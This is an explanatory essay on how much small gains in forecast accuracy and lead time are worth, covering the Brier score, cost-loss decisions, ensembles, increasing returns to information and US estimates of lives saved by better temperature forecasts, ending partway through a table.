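# The Economic Value of Small Gains in Forecast Accuracy and Horizon

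## What makes a forecast better, and what it means to value one

A forecast is a statement about something people do not yet know, usually because it has not happened, such as tomorrow's rainfall, next month's copper price or the result of an election. Farmers, grid operators, investors and governments use forecasts because they have to choose before they know the outcome. A forecast can improve by coming closer to what happens or by being available earlier. Either improvement may be worth a great deal of money or nothing, depending on who has the forecast and what they can do with it. A frost warning is just as useful to a fruit grower when the neighbours have it too, but a forecast of tomorrow's share price makes money for its holder only while other traders lack it.

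Machine learning has made the question matter more in practice by making prediction cheaper. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weather models now often beat physics-based ones on common measures with orders of magnitude less computing. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) describes startups, academic groups and app developers making specialised forecasts that used to require a national weather centre's supercomputing budget. Once decent predictions are cheap, an investor or a government needs to know how much the next improvement would be worth, which can be very different from the total value of prediction.

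### Accuracy, skill and lead time

Accuracy is how closely forecasts agree with outcomes, and the error is the gap between the two. For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters usually square each error and take the average. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling and makes large errors count for more. If the errors average zero, the average squared error is the error variance, and its square root is the standard deviation of the error. Errors of +3, −3, +1 and −1 degrees give a variance of (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2 degrees. Forecasts that run consistently too warm also have a bias, which is easier to reduce than the variance because a known bias can be subtracted.

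Many forecasts concern events that either happen or do not, and here the usual measure is the Brier score: the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. For a single forecast of a 70% chance of rain:

- rain falls: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the day stays dry: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A lower score is better. The score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) by Brier, a US Weather Bureau meteorologist. His version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. The version now common counts only one of them and runs from 0 to 1.

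Brier worried that forecasters would play the scoring system instead of reporting what they thought, and his score removes the incentive to do so. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but announces q. The forecaster should then expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is and does not depend on q. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p.

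Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, rain fell only about half the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated just by announcing the long-run frequency of rain every morning, which doesn't help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one.

This is why forecasters also measure skill, meaning accuracy relative to a simple reference such as the long-run average. A guide by the World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts, 83% of which turn out right. It rained on only 105 of the 365 days, so a forecaster who ruled out rain every day would have been right 71% of the time. A skill score expresses the improvement over the reference as a fraction, calculated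 as one minus the ratio of the forecast's score to the reference's score. Brier's paper includes ten actual forecasts that score 0.19 on his scale. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 55%.

How much a forecast appears to improve depends on the reference it is compared with. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) predicts when the monsoon rains will start in different parts of India. For one region, if the rains have not arrived by June 26, the historical distribution of start dates gives only a 9% chance that they will start in the following week, because in most years they have already begun. A farmer knows they have not, and updating the historical record for that fact raises the chance to 42%. At a lead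 of one week, the paper's forecasts improved on the fixed historical average by about 25% in Brier score, but on the updated expectation by only about 15%, which is the better guide to what a farmer gains.

Lead time, or horizon, is the time between the issue of a forecast and the event it concerns. Skill generally falls as lead time grows. Masiwal and colleagues tested six AI models and a physics-based one on the start of the monsoon in central India. At lead times of up to 15 days, most had errors around two days smaller than those from using the historical average date as the forecast. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most did about as well as that average or worse. An advance that raises skill at every lead time therefore also extends how far ahead a forecast is useful.

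### Why skill and value come apart

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three senses in which a forecast can be good, and most later work relies on this distinction. Consistency means that the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement. Quality means that it matches what happened, and includes accuracy and skill. Value is the extra benefit, economic or otherwise, that people get by using it in their decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, start from Murphy's statement that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value".

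A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is a standard example of high quality and little value, since nobody would have planned for rain. Conversely, a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but puts each one in the wrong place scores poorly on most measures, but a forecaster drafting a public warning may still find its forecast very useful.

Murphy warned that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is nonlinear, and that value can even fall as a measure of quality improves if the measure captures only one aspect of quality. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) gives a recent example. It compares the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with a machine-learning model, ArchesWeatherGen, on European temperatures in 2021. The two performed about equally on standard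 measures fifteen days ahead. The study then simulated growers deciding whether to protect plants against frost. Using the machine-learning model cut costs by up to 15% for hardy plants, which die only in severe cold, but raised them by up to 11% for sensitive plants. Raeth and Ludwig had to invent the growers' costs and covered a single year, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the opposite results for the two kinds of plant suggest that no single ranking of forecasts holds for every user.

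This is because a general score averages over all the situations where a forecast might be used, while each user cares about only a few of them. *GenCast* (2023), the paper on another machine-learning weather model, criticizes the Brier score for putting much of its weight on probability thresholds at which nobody acts. People preparing for a disaster, for instance, often want to act when the chance is still small. Palmer and Richardson show that a skillful rain forecast can be worthless to users for whom protection is very cheap or very expensive relative to the loss it prevents.

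### What a forecast is worth

Economists define the value of a forecast to a user as the user's expected payoff with it minus their expected payoff without it. For example, a street vendor has to load a cart each morning with either umbrellas or ice cream. It rains on 40% of days. The right stock earns $100 and the wrong stock $20.

With no forecast, the vendor does best by always taking ice cream, and earns 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $20 = $68 a day on average. With a perfect forecast, the vendor would earn $100 every day, so the forecast is worth $32 a day. With a forecast that is right 80% of the time, on wet and dry days alike, the vendor would earn an average of 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $20 = $84 a day by following it, so it is worth $16 a day.

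For a lone user who understands the forecast and is free to ignore it, this value cannot be negative, because the user can always do what they would have done anyway. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues prove this for farmers. The result holds on average, so the vendor can still lose $80 on a day when they follow a wrong forecast. It does not hold for people who take a forecast at face value when it is worse than what they already knew. It also does not hold among rivals. For example, if everyone knows that a card player has seen the other hands, the others may refuse to bet.

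The $16 is the total value of the forecast, the difference between having it and having none. The marginal value is what a small improvement adds. Raising the vendor's forecast from 80% to 81% right is worth 80 cents a day, but raising it from 50% to 60% would have been worth nothing, because at 60% the vendor still earns no more than by always selling ice cream. Neither figure can be worked out from the total alone. *Value of Imperfect Information*, a set of university lecture notes from CEVE 421/521, describes the general pattern. Forecasts are worth most to people who are close to undecided, and even a much better forecast adds little when the choice is already obvious.

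Whether the marginal value of information eventually shrinks, as it does for most goods, depends partly on how we measure information. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) argues for diminishing returns. It measures the amount of information by how far people's beliefs move on average, and assumes that the user gets the most useful information of each amount. Forecasters who serve millions of people can rarely tailor an improvement to one user, so flat stretches like the vendor's remain possible.

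A forecast's private value is what it is worth to its holder, and its social value is everyone's gains minus everyone's losses. Suppose a trader learns a week early that frost will destroy part of the coffee crop, buys coffee at today's price, and makes $1 million when the price jumps. The forecast's private value is $1 million, but its social value is roughly zero, because the people who sold the coffee gave up the same $1 million and there is no more coffee than before. If growers had the same forecast and could use it to protect $1 million worth of coffee, society would gain $1 million minus the cost of protection.

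In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) gave an extreme version of this point. He asked how much a whole community should pay for all its members to know the future with certainty, and answered "NONE". A blog post that reprints the passage, *social value of homo economicus* (2009), objects that this contradicts common sense. The objection is right wherever people can do more about the future than trade on it, as the coffee growers can. A forecast can also be worth more to society than to its provider, since a weather service that gives its forecasts away creates far more value than it collects.

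### How people measure value

Estimating a forecast's value requires comparing what happens with it to what would happen without it, but nobody can observe both. Researchers have several methods for working around this problem, and each leaves something out.

Weather forecasts are largely public goods, so they have few market prices, as an article from the publisher Tudor Rose explains. Economists therefore survey households about what they would pay for forecasts, a method called stated preference. Guidance from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, covers its best-known form, contingent valuation. Analysts also use willingness to pay to put a monetary value on preventing deaths. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to cut their risk of death by one in 10,000, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. The Tudor Rose article uses the $5 million figure, and the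 US Environmental Protection Agency uses a similar one. The weakness of surveys is that respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. They are also unlikely to know how much their airline or power company depends on forecasts, and few can say what a 2% improvement would be worth to them.

Revealed preference estimates a forecast's value from what people do, such as what a firm pays for a private forecast or how growers change their planting dates when a new one appears. What people do is better evidence than what they say, but a free forecast has no price to observe. People also act on what they believe a forecast is worth, which can be very different from its actual benefit. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues imagine an official who pays a startup millions for rainfall predictions that beat a simple baseline by 30%, unaware that free models would have beaten it by 45%.

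With a decision model, the analyst writes down the available actions, payoffs and probabilities and calculates the result, as with the vendor, without studying how people behave. This is the easiest way to isolate a marginal improvement, because the analyst can change the accuracy and hold everything else fixed. But the payoffs are often guesswork. Raeth and Ludwig looked for weather decisions already written as explicit cost functions and found none. Analysts who use these models also tend to assume that users respond perfectly, whereas a farmer may misread "90% chance of rain" as a warning of heavy rain and pay for unnecessary flood protection.

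Field trials capture real behaviour by giving the forecast to a random group of people and comparing them with the rest. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues show why harvests and profits, the obvious outcomes to compare, can mislead. A one-season trial covers only one season's weather, so the effect it measures may be far from the forecast's average effect over many years. Adding more farmers only narrows the margin of error around that one year's effect.

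Profits can also be a misleading measure of a forecast's value when farmers are cautious about risk. Suppose ordinary seed earns a farmer 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, while drought-tolerant seed earns 64 either way, and the farmer's satisfaction is the square root of income. The farmer believes the chance of drought is 10%, and so plants ordinary seed. If a forecast raises that estimate to 30%, tolerant seed becomes the better choice, with a satisfaction of 8 against an expected 7 for ordinary seed. Switching lowers expected income from 70 to 64, so the forecast would appear harmful in a trial that measured profits. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues suggest testing whether farmers change their decisions instead. Such a test can show that a forecast has value to people who understand it, but not how much.

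Trading profits provide a measure in money, often within days, but they reflect luck and the reward for bearing risk as well as the value of the forecast. Even without those factors, they measure only private value, some of which comes at other traders' expense. Trading on good information can also improve prices that other people use, a benefit the trader's profit leaves out. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) describe growing concern about the social value of cheaper information in asset markets, with policy proposals ranging from subsidies for acquiring information to taxes on trading. Trading profits alone are not enough to settle that debate, because the same profit could accompany a social gain or a social loss.

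## How accuracy becomes value in a single decision

The street vendor's gain of 80 cents a day from one more percentage point of accuracy depended on what umbrellas and ice cream earned. To work out who gains from a better forecast, and by how much, meteorologists use a more general model, called the cost-loss model, in which a user either pays to protect against bad weather or takes the chance. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* dates the model to the early twentieth century. It is simple enough to solve by hand, and it shows why the same improvement can be worth thousands of dollars to one user and nothing to another.

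### When to protect

Suppose a port can pay $100,000 to secure its cranes before a possible storm. If it doesn't and the storm arrives, it suffers $1 million of damage. Write C for the cost of protecting, L for the loss, and q for the chance of a storm. Protecting costs C whatever happens. Not protecting costs L if the storm arrives and nothing if it doesn't, an average of qL. The port should therefore protect when qL is greater than C, that is, when q is greater than C/L. This fraction is the cost-loss ratio, a. For the port a = 0.1, so it should secure the cranes whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%.

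Most of the ratios researchers have estimated are low. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Sensible users therefore often protect against events that probably won't happen, and a run of false alarms does not prove they were wrong to act.

Richardson shows that two complications change the threshold but leave the rest of the model intact. If securing the cranes prevented only half the damage, the port would compare its $100,000 cost with the $500,000 saved, and its threshold would rise to 20%. A port that would struggle to survive a $1 million loss might act at probabilities below 10%.

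The probabilities have to be calibrated. A user with a ratio of 0.6 who trusted Brier's overconfident forecasters would have protected whenever the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, paying 0.6L to avoid an average loss of about 0.5L. The user can generally correct this by relabelling the forecasts, treating "80%" as 50% from then on.

### Relative economic value

The value of a whole forecasting system depends partly on the base rate s, which is how often the event happens. A port with no forecast can protect every time, at a cost of C, or never, at an average cost of sL, and it will choose the cheaper option. With perfect forecasts it would pay C only when a storm was coming, an average of sC.

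Real forecasts fall in between. Suppose forecasters issue plain warnings, and the port protects after each one. The hit rate, H, is the share of storms that follow a warning. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of storm-free occasions on which forecasters issue a warning anyway. The port's average expense is then the sum of:

- protection before storms that arrive: HsC
- protection on false alarms: F(1 − s)C
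- damage from storms that come without warning: (1 − H)sL

Relative economic value, V, is the saving from these forecasts divided by the saving from perfect ones. Dividing every expense by L turns C into a and gives:

V = [min(a, s) − Fa(1 − s) + Hs(1 − a) − s] / [min(a, s) − sa]

A forecast with V = 1 is as good as perfect foresight, and one with V = 0 is no better than knowing the base rate. If V is negative, the user would do better to ignore the warnings.

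When a user's cost-loss ratio a equals the base rate s, always protecting and never protecting cost the same. The numerator is then s(1 − s)(H − F) and the denominator is s(1 − s), so V = H − F. No other user gets a higher V. When a is below s, V = 1 − F − (1 − H) × s(1 − a)/[a(1 − s)], which rises as a rises towards s. When a is above s, V = H − F × a(1 − s)/[s(1 − a)], which falls as a rises.

The peak also appears in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), which examines when electric utilities should position repair crews for weather-driven power outages. Value was highest at a cost-loss ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency of the events. A utility at that ratio would get about 38% of a perfect forecast's benefit from a forecast made one day ahead and 30% from one made five days ahead.

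The formula also gives the value of a small improvement. Suppose damaging storms threaten the port on 10% of occasions, the false-alarm rate is 0.1, and better forecasting raises the hit rate from 0.70 to 0.75. A second port faces the same storms and the same $1 million loss, but protection costs it $500,000.

| Average expense per decision | First port (a = 0.1) | Second port (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
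| Best choice without a forecast | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Following warnings, H = 0.70 | $46,000 | $110,000 |
| Following warnings, H = 0.75 | $41,500 | $107,500 |
| Perfect forecasts | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| V, before and after | 0.60, then 0.65 | −0.20, then −0.15 |

The first port gains an average of $4,500 per decision. The better forecasts predict one more storm in every 200 decisions, and protecting against that storm saves $900,000 (the damage avoided minus the cost of protecting). The second port gains nothing because following the warnings, though less costly than before, still costs more than never protecting.

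The second port has good reason to ignore the warnings, because acting on one is worthwhile only if the chance of a storm is above 50%. At the old hit rate, forecasters issue warnings on 16 occasions in 100, and storms arrive on 7 of those 16, so a warning means a 44% chance of a storm. The improvement raises that to 45%. If false alarms stayed as common as before, the hit rate would have to pass 0.90 before the second port gained from following the warnings. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.07, with the hit rate still at 0.70, would make the warnings worth $3,500 per decision to the second port. The same cut would save the first port $2,700, less than it gains from the extra hits, so the choice between catching more storms and issuing fewer false alarms affects which users benefit more.

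Published values of V are often upper limits. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) tries many probability thresholds at each cost-loss ratio and reports the best result. It calls this the maximum potential value, since a road authority would have to choose its threshold in advance. In their study of frost protection and other weather decisions, Raeth and Ludwig come closer to a user's experience by comparing, for every forecast, the cost the user should have expected with the cost that followed. They do this before averaging because averages can hide bad individual forecasts.

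A user may also need a quantity that the model doesn't directly predict. A grower worried about frost needs to know the lowest temperature of the night, but many AI models give temperatures only at set hours. The lowest of those temperatures is usually above the true minimum and never below it, so the forecasts will miss some frosts. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict daily minimums and similar quantities directly.

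### Probabilities instead of warnings

Users of a plain warning must all act at the same level of risk, whatever their cost-loss ratios. Richardson examined a single European forecast, issued five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. Users with ratios near 0.3 could get up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, but those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none.

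Probabilities let each user apply their own threshold. Forecasters usually produce them with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or vary in how they run. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict rain, the stated chance is 30%. In Richardson's rain example, the ensemble was worth more than the single forecast at every cost-loss ratio and was useful to a much wider range of users.

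AI models show the same pattern. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) started with Aardvark Weather, an AI model that turns raw observations into a single forecast. They added random variation to two parts of the model so that it produced 49 different forecasts. They then tested both versions on temperatures, winds and pressures from 2018 that were in the highest or lowest tenth of the local record, so the base rate was about 0.1, as at the ports.

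One day ahead, the single forecast had positive value only for users with cost-loss ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble was useful from 0.01 to 0.89. Richardson's raisin driers and orchardists have ratios below 0.06, so they would have gained nothing from the single forecast even at this short lead.

The table gives relative economic value for the best-placed users in the tests by Almeida and colleagues.

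| Event | Days ahead | Single forecast | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremes of six weather variables, worldwide grid | 10 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Unusual heat or cold at weather stations | 1 | 0.47 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Unusual heat or cold at weather stations | 10 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.26–0.27 |
| Unusually strong wind at weather stations | 1 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Unusually strong wind at weather stations | 7 | none | none |

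The single forecast lost value faster as lead time grew, because small errors spread over time and a yes-or-no forecast doesn't show the resulting uncertainty. For strong winds, neither version was useful more than a week ahead.

Some of the ensemble's advantage comes from accuracy, since the average of its 49 forecasts had errors about 11% smaller than the single forecast's. But the ensemble can be more valuable even when its average is not more accurate. At a sparse set of stations in the Pacific, its average temperature forecast was up to 13% less accurate than the single forecast two to four days ahead, yet the ensemble was still more valuable. At West African stations, the ensemble and the single forecast had similar temperature errors at most lead times, but for unusual heat five days ahead, the ensemble's peak value was 0.29 and the single forecast's was 0.03.

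The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single forecast because it treats every prediction as a 0% or 100% chance. Palmer and Richardson note that users can estimate a single forecast's range of uncertainty from its past errors. This makes the forecast more valuable, though in their experience still less valuable than an ensemble several days ahead. An ensemble with poorly calibrated probabilities can also be less useful than a single forecast in some cases. For strong winds one day ahead, the single forecast in the 2026 tests was useful up to a ratio of 0.28 and the ensemble only up to 0.25, possibly because the ensemble's spread at the stations was slightly too narrow.

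Almeida and colleagues needed little computing for the improvement, less than two days on one multi-chip machine at a time. The result remains well behind the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' ensemble in probabilistic accuracy, especially in the first few days.

### Choices of degree

Many decisions involve choosing an amount, such as how much power to buy, how many nurses to schedule, or how much to bet. A common model assumes that the loss grows with the square of the error. Suppose an electricity supplier buys tomorrow's power today. If an error of 10 megawatts costs $1,000, an error of 20 megawatts costs $4,000.

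The supplier does best by buying the average amount that the forecast implies. Its average loss is then $10 times the error variance. If the standard deviation of the error is 20 megawatts, the loss averages $10 × 20² = $4,000 a day. Halving the standard deviation removes three quarters of the loss:

- from 20 to 10 megawatts saves $3,000 a day
- from 10 to 5 saves $750
- from 5 to 2.5 saves about $188

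Even small improvements in the forecast save money, because the supplier can adjust its purchase to any change. But the savings shrink as the forecast gets better. Reducing the standard deviation by one megawatt saves $390 a day when it starts at 20 megawatts, but only $30 when it starts at 2. On this model, people who already have excellent forecasts should pay little for better ones, unless more money is now at stake.

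Returns diminish here because improvement is measured by the standard deviation of the error. Measured by error variance, returns are constant, because each unit removed saves $10 a day. Measured by the forecast's correlation with actual demand, they can increase. Suppose the supplier starts with no forecast and a standard deviation of 20, then buys a forecast with correlation r, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The forecast removes a fraction r² of the variance, so it is worth $4,000 × r² a day. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.1 is therefore worth $40 a day, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 is worth $680.

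A developer deciding whether to continue a project needs to know which of these measures tracks its costs. If each measurement of demand costs the same and the errors are independent, diminishing returns set in immediately. When the errors vary as much as demand itself, the first measurement cuts the average loss from $4,000 to $2,000, the second to $1,333 and the third to $1,000. If costs instead rise in proportion to correlation, the early work reduces the loss least per dollar spent.

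### When a little information is worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that the first small amount of information can have a marginal value of zero. When it does, and a larger amount is worth something, the marginal value of information must rise over some range.

Their theorem assumes that the world can be in only a finite number of states and that the user can receive only a finite number of signals. It also assumes that, as information increases from zero, the probability of each signal changes smoothly and the user's best action changes continuously, starting from a single action that is best whatever the signal.

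The electricity supplier already buys the best amount given what it knows, so a slightly different purchase makes almost no difference to its average loss. A weak signal justifies only a slight change, and that change is in the right direction only slightly more often than the wrong one. The signal's value depends on the product of these two small quantities, which is why it grows with r² instead of r.

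A small gain in accuracy can also have no value when there are only two actions to choose between. The second port secures its cranes only if the chance of a storm exceeds 50%. Storms arrive on 10% of occasions, so weak evidence that raises the chance to 12% doesn't change the decision.

Increasing returns change how people buy information. Suppose the supplier could buy forecasts at $2,000 a day for each unit of correlation. A forecast with a correlation of 0.1 would cost $200 and save $40. The supplier would break even at a correlation of 0.5 and come out $2,000 ahead with a perfect forecast. It should therefore buy a highly accurate forecast or none at all. If the price rose past $4,000, it would switch from buying a perfect forecast to buying none. Radner and Stiglitz concluded that people would not buy small quantities of information and would tend to specialise in producing it.

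The theorem is less general than it first appeared. In *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, Chade and Schlee (2000) described the required assumptions as "fairly strong". A longer version, *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), extended the result to infinitely many states and signals, which most economic models of information need. It also gave examples in which the result fails.

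In one of these examples, the user is indifferent between the available actions. Even the slightest evidence is then enough to determine the choice, so the first small amount of information has positive marginal value. The first port is in this position because its cost-loss ratio equals the base rate. It would benefit from any warning system whose hit rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

In another example, more information means a greater chance of learning the truth for certain. A forecaster who makes no forecast on 99 days and a perfect forecast on the hundredth provides very little information on average, but the user can act on all of it. Perfect forecasts would save the second port $50,000 per decision, so receiving them on one occasion in 20, with no forecast on the others, would be worth an average of $2,500 per decision. This is more than the port gained from raising the hit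 rate on every occasion from 0.70 to 0.75, which was worth nothing.

Chade and Schlee show that once information has a price, increasing returns are more than a matter of units, because changing the units changes the cost curve along with the value curve. A buyer who loses money on a small purchase and makes money on a large one does so in any units. Counting observations doesn't always give diminishing returns either. Chade and Schlee construct a user for whom each additional observation is worth more than the one before, without limit. They conclude that their conditions are strong but that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any general model.

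*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) defines a measure of how quickly signals become informative as their quantity rises from zero. The measure depends only on the information. If it is zero, the first small amount of information has no marginal value to anyone. If it is positive, the marginal value is positive for at least one possible user. A developer with a barely informative forecast might therefore find customers among people close to a decision threshold, but only if the measure is positive for that forecast.

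*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, by the economist Mark Whitmeyer, applies the idea of occasional certainty more generally to argue for diminishing returns. Suppose the best package containing one unit of information is worth $10 to a user, and the best with three units is worth $16. Tossing a coin to decide which package to provide counts as providing two units, because Whitmeyer measures information by the average movement in beliefs. The coin toss is worth $13 on average, so the best two-unit package must be worth at least $13. The second unit therefore adds at least $3 and the third at most $3, so returns cannot increase.

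Whitmeyer also considers the opposite extreme, in which the user gets the least useful information of each size. If the user has only a few actions to choose from, the first small amount of information is worth nothing for almost any starting belief, because it can all go into changes of belief that never reach a threshold.

Most forecast improvements probably fall between these extremes. Whitmeyer's favourable case is most realistic for a consultant with one client, because the consultant can concentrate on that client's difficult decisions. A public weather service has little scope to do this, but it benefits from the variety of its users.

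### Why many users smooth out the thresholds

When forecasters raise the stated chance of a storm from 30% to 31%, only people with cost-loss ratios between 0.30 and 0.31 change their decision. In a large and varied population, almost any change in the forecast affects somebody, so the total value responds even to small changes that make no difference to most individuals.

We can calculate the total exactly if everyone faces the same loss L and their cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose forecasters state a probability q. If the event occurs, everyone with a ratio above q is unprotected and loses L − C more than with perfect foresight, an average of L(1 − q)²/2 over the whole population. If the event does not occur, everyone with a ratio below q has wasted the cost of protecting, an average of Lq²/2 over the whole population.

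These expressions are the Brier score multiplied by L/2. Although each person has a sharp threshold, the result for the group is a smooth squared error. Palmer and Richardson credit Murphy (1966) with the resulting theorem that the Brier skill score equals the share of a perfect forecast's benefit that such a population receives from the forecast.

Weak information still has little value after averaging removes the thresholds. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and calibrated forecasters announce either 50% plus d or 50% minus d. The forecast is worth Ld²/2 per person. If L is $1,000, raising d from zero to one percentage point is worth 5 cents per decision, while raising it from 20 points to 21 is worth $2.05, about 41 times as much. A new forecast that barely improves on the long-run average is therefore nearly worthless even to a large public, but the same increase in d may be well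 worth paying for in an established forecast.

Most known cost-loss ratios are low rather than evenly spread, so the Brier skill score can badly understate what real users gain, particularly for rare events. In Richardson's example, heavy rain (over 20 mm in a day) occurred 2% of the time. Five-day forecasts of it had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, but the users who benefited most could get about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

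How quickly returns diminish also depends on who the users are. Richardson calculated the effect of adding forecasts to an otherwise perfect ensemble. Increasing the number from 10 to 50 helped all users, but going beyond 50 added little for a common event. Ensembles of several hundred forecasts could still bring gains when the event happens 1% of the time and users are concentrated at low cost-loss ratios. A weather centre that judged its ensemble by the Brier skill score alone might stop adding forecasts too early.

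Palmer and Richardson extend the averaging from one event to many by averaging the Brier skill score over every possible rainfall threshold, giving more weight to amounts that occur more often. This gives a standard measure called the continuous ranked probability skill score, which roughly doubled for the European Centre's rain forecasts in the 15 years to 2014. For illustration, they suppose that perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.2 would then raise savings from €10 billion to €20 billion, and each further hundredth would add €1 billion. Field estimates for heat, cold and hurricanes give a better idea of the real amounts.

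For savings to rise linearly with the forecast score, people must also decide separately. When a regional governor decides whether to evacuate a coastal city, a million residents share one threshold. If the governor will order an evacuation at a 20% chance of a hurricane strike, a better forecast that raises the estimated chance from 12% to 15% doesn't change the decision for any of them, while one that raises it from 19% to 21% changes it for all of them.

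## Measured returns to more accurate weather forecasts

In a cost-loss model, the analyst supplies the costs. Two groups of economists have instead measured the deaths and damage that followed past forecast errors in the United States. Both find large benefits from greater accuracy, but their main estimates depend heavily on what they count and have changed considerably between drafts.

### Which temperature errors kill

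*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) links deaths in the continental United States to the temperature forecasts that the National Weather Service issued the day before. The data cover every recorded death from April 2005 to July 2017, by county and day. The forecasts were already good, with a standard deviation of about 1.15°C for the error in a day's average temperature.

More accurate temperature forecasts do not necessarily save lives, because the effects of opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose that 100 people in a region die on a hot day if the forecast is right, and 106 if it is two degrees too cool, because fewer people take precautions. Suppose also that forecasts two degrees too hot are equally common. If extra caution means that only 94 people die after those forecasts, eliminating both errors would save nobody. If 100 die, the average with errors is 103, and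 accurate forecasts save an average of three lives per hot day.

In general, greater accuracy reduces average mortality only if mortality risk is convex in the forecast error. This means that the curve of deaths against error bends upwards, so errors in opposite directions raise average deaths. Whether it bends upwards depends on the precautions people take. Spending the day in an air-conditioned room protects people however hot it gets, so a forecast that leads them to take more precautions than they need may even save lives. Other precautions, such as clothing, suit a particular temperature and work less well if the day is hotter or colder.

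To measure the curve, Shrader and colleagues compare days in the same county and month of the year that had similar actual temperatures but different forecast errors. They count deaths over six days so that a death that heat brings forward by only a day or two does not count as a life lost. They treat the errors as random because forecasters have already used what they know about the coming weather, so the remaining errors should be unpredictable.

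Deaths rise when forecasts understate extreme heat or cold. On days with a forecast average above 30°C, each extra degree by which the forecast was too cool added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people, about 3% of a normal day's deaths. On days with a forecast below freezing, each extra degree by which it was too warm added 0.013 deaths per 100,000. Forecasts that were too hot on the hot days or too cold on the freezing days had no clear effect. The upward bend in the relationship between forecast error and deaths is statistically significant in every temperature range except below freezing.

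Forecasts can affect deaths only if people act on them. Shrader and colleagues test whether people do, using a national survey of how Americans spend their time. On very hot days with the same actual temperature, a forecast one degree hotter led people to spend 40 fewer minutes on leisure and more time on household tasks. Home electricity use rose by 0.14%. Forty minutes is a surprisingly large response to one degree, so the direction of this result is more credible than its size.

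Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the standard deviation of forecast error would save 2,243 lives a year, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 1,000 to 3,500. Because they model deaths as rising with the square of the error, perfect forecasts would save only about 750 more lives a year.

### Why the net benefit is a tenth of the gross

In a March 2022 draft, Shrader and colleagues put the saving at 1,700 lives and $16 billion a year. The 2023 version raises this to about 2,200 lives and $21 billion, valuing each life at $9.5 million, a US government figure. It also estimates that people would be willing to pay $2.1 billion for the improvement, after allowing for the cost of acting on it.

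Those costs can be large even when people spend little money. Suppose a better forecast persuades a million people to give up an afternoon outdoors that each values at $9, and this prevents one death. If preventing a death is valued at $9.5 million, the net benefit is $500,000, because people have given up $9 million of enjoyment.

Nobody records such sacrifices, so Shrader and colleagues infer the net value from theory. They assume that people take precautions until one more would cost as much as the reduction in risk is worth to them. The extra precautions that a slightly better forecast prompts are then worth little more than they cost, so the lives they save add almost nothing to the net value. Almost all of it comes from the benefit of facing less uncertainty.

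The two figures therefore depend on different curves. For a small reduction in error variance, the benefit per person per day is:

- gross: half the value of a life, times the curvature of death risk in the forecast error
- net: half the value of a life, times the curvature of death risk in the temperature itself, adjusted for how people respond to forecasts

On days with a forecast between 15 and 30°C, the unadjusted curvature is 0.0055 deaths per 100,000 people per squared degree and the adjusted curvature is about 0.0018, so the net benefit is about a third of the gross benefit. Above 30°C, the risk of death curves steeply with temperature, but people's strong responses to forecasts flatten the curve, and the adjusted curvature is roughly zero.

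| Forecast average temperature | Days a year | Lives saved by halving the error | Net value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0°C | 35 | 116 | −$0.6 billion |
| 0–15°C | 136 | 790 | −$1.2 billion |
| 15–30°C | 188 | 1,291 | $3.9 billion |
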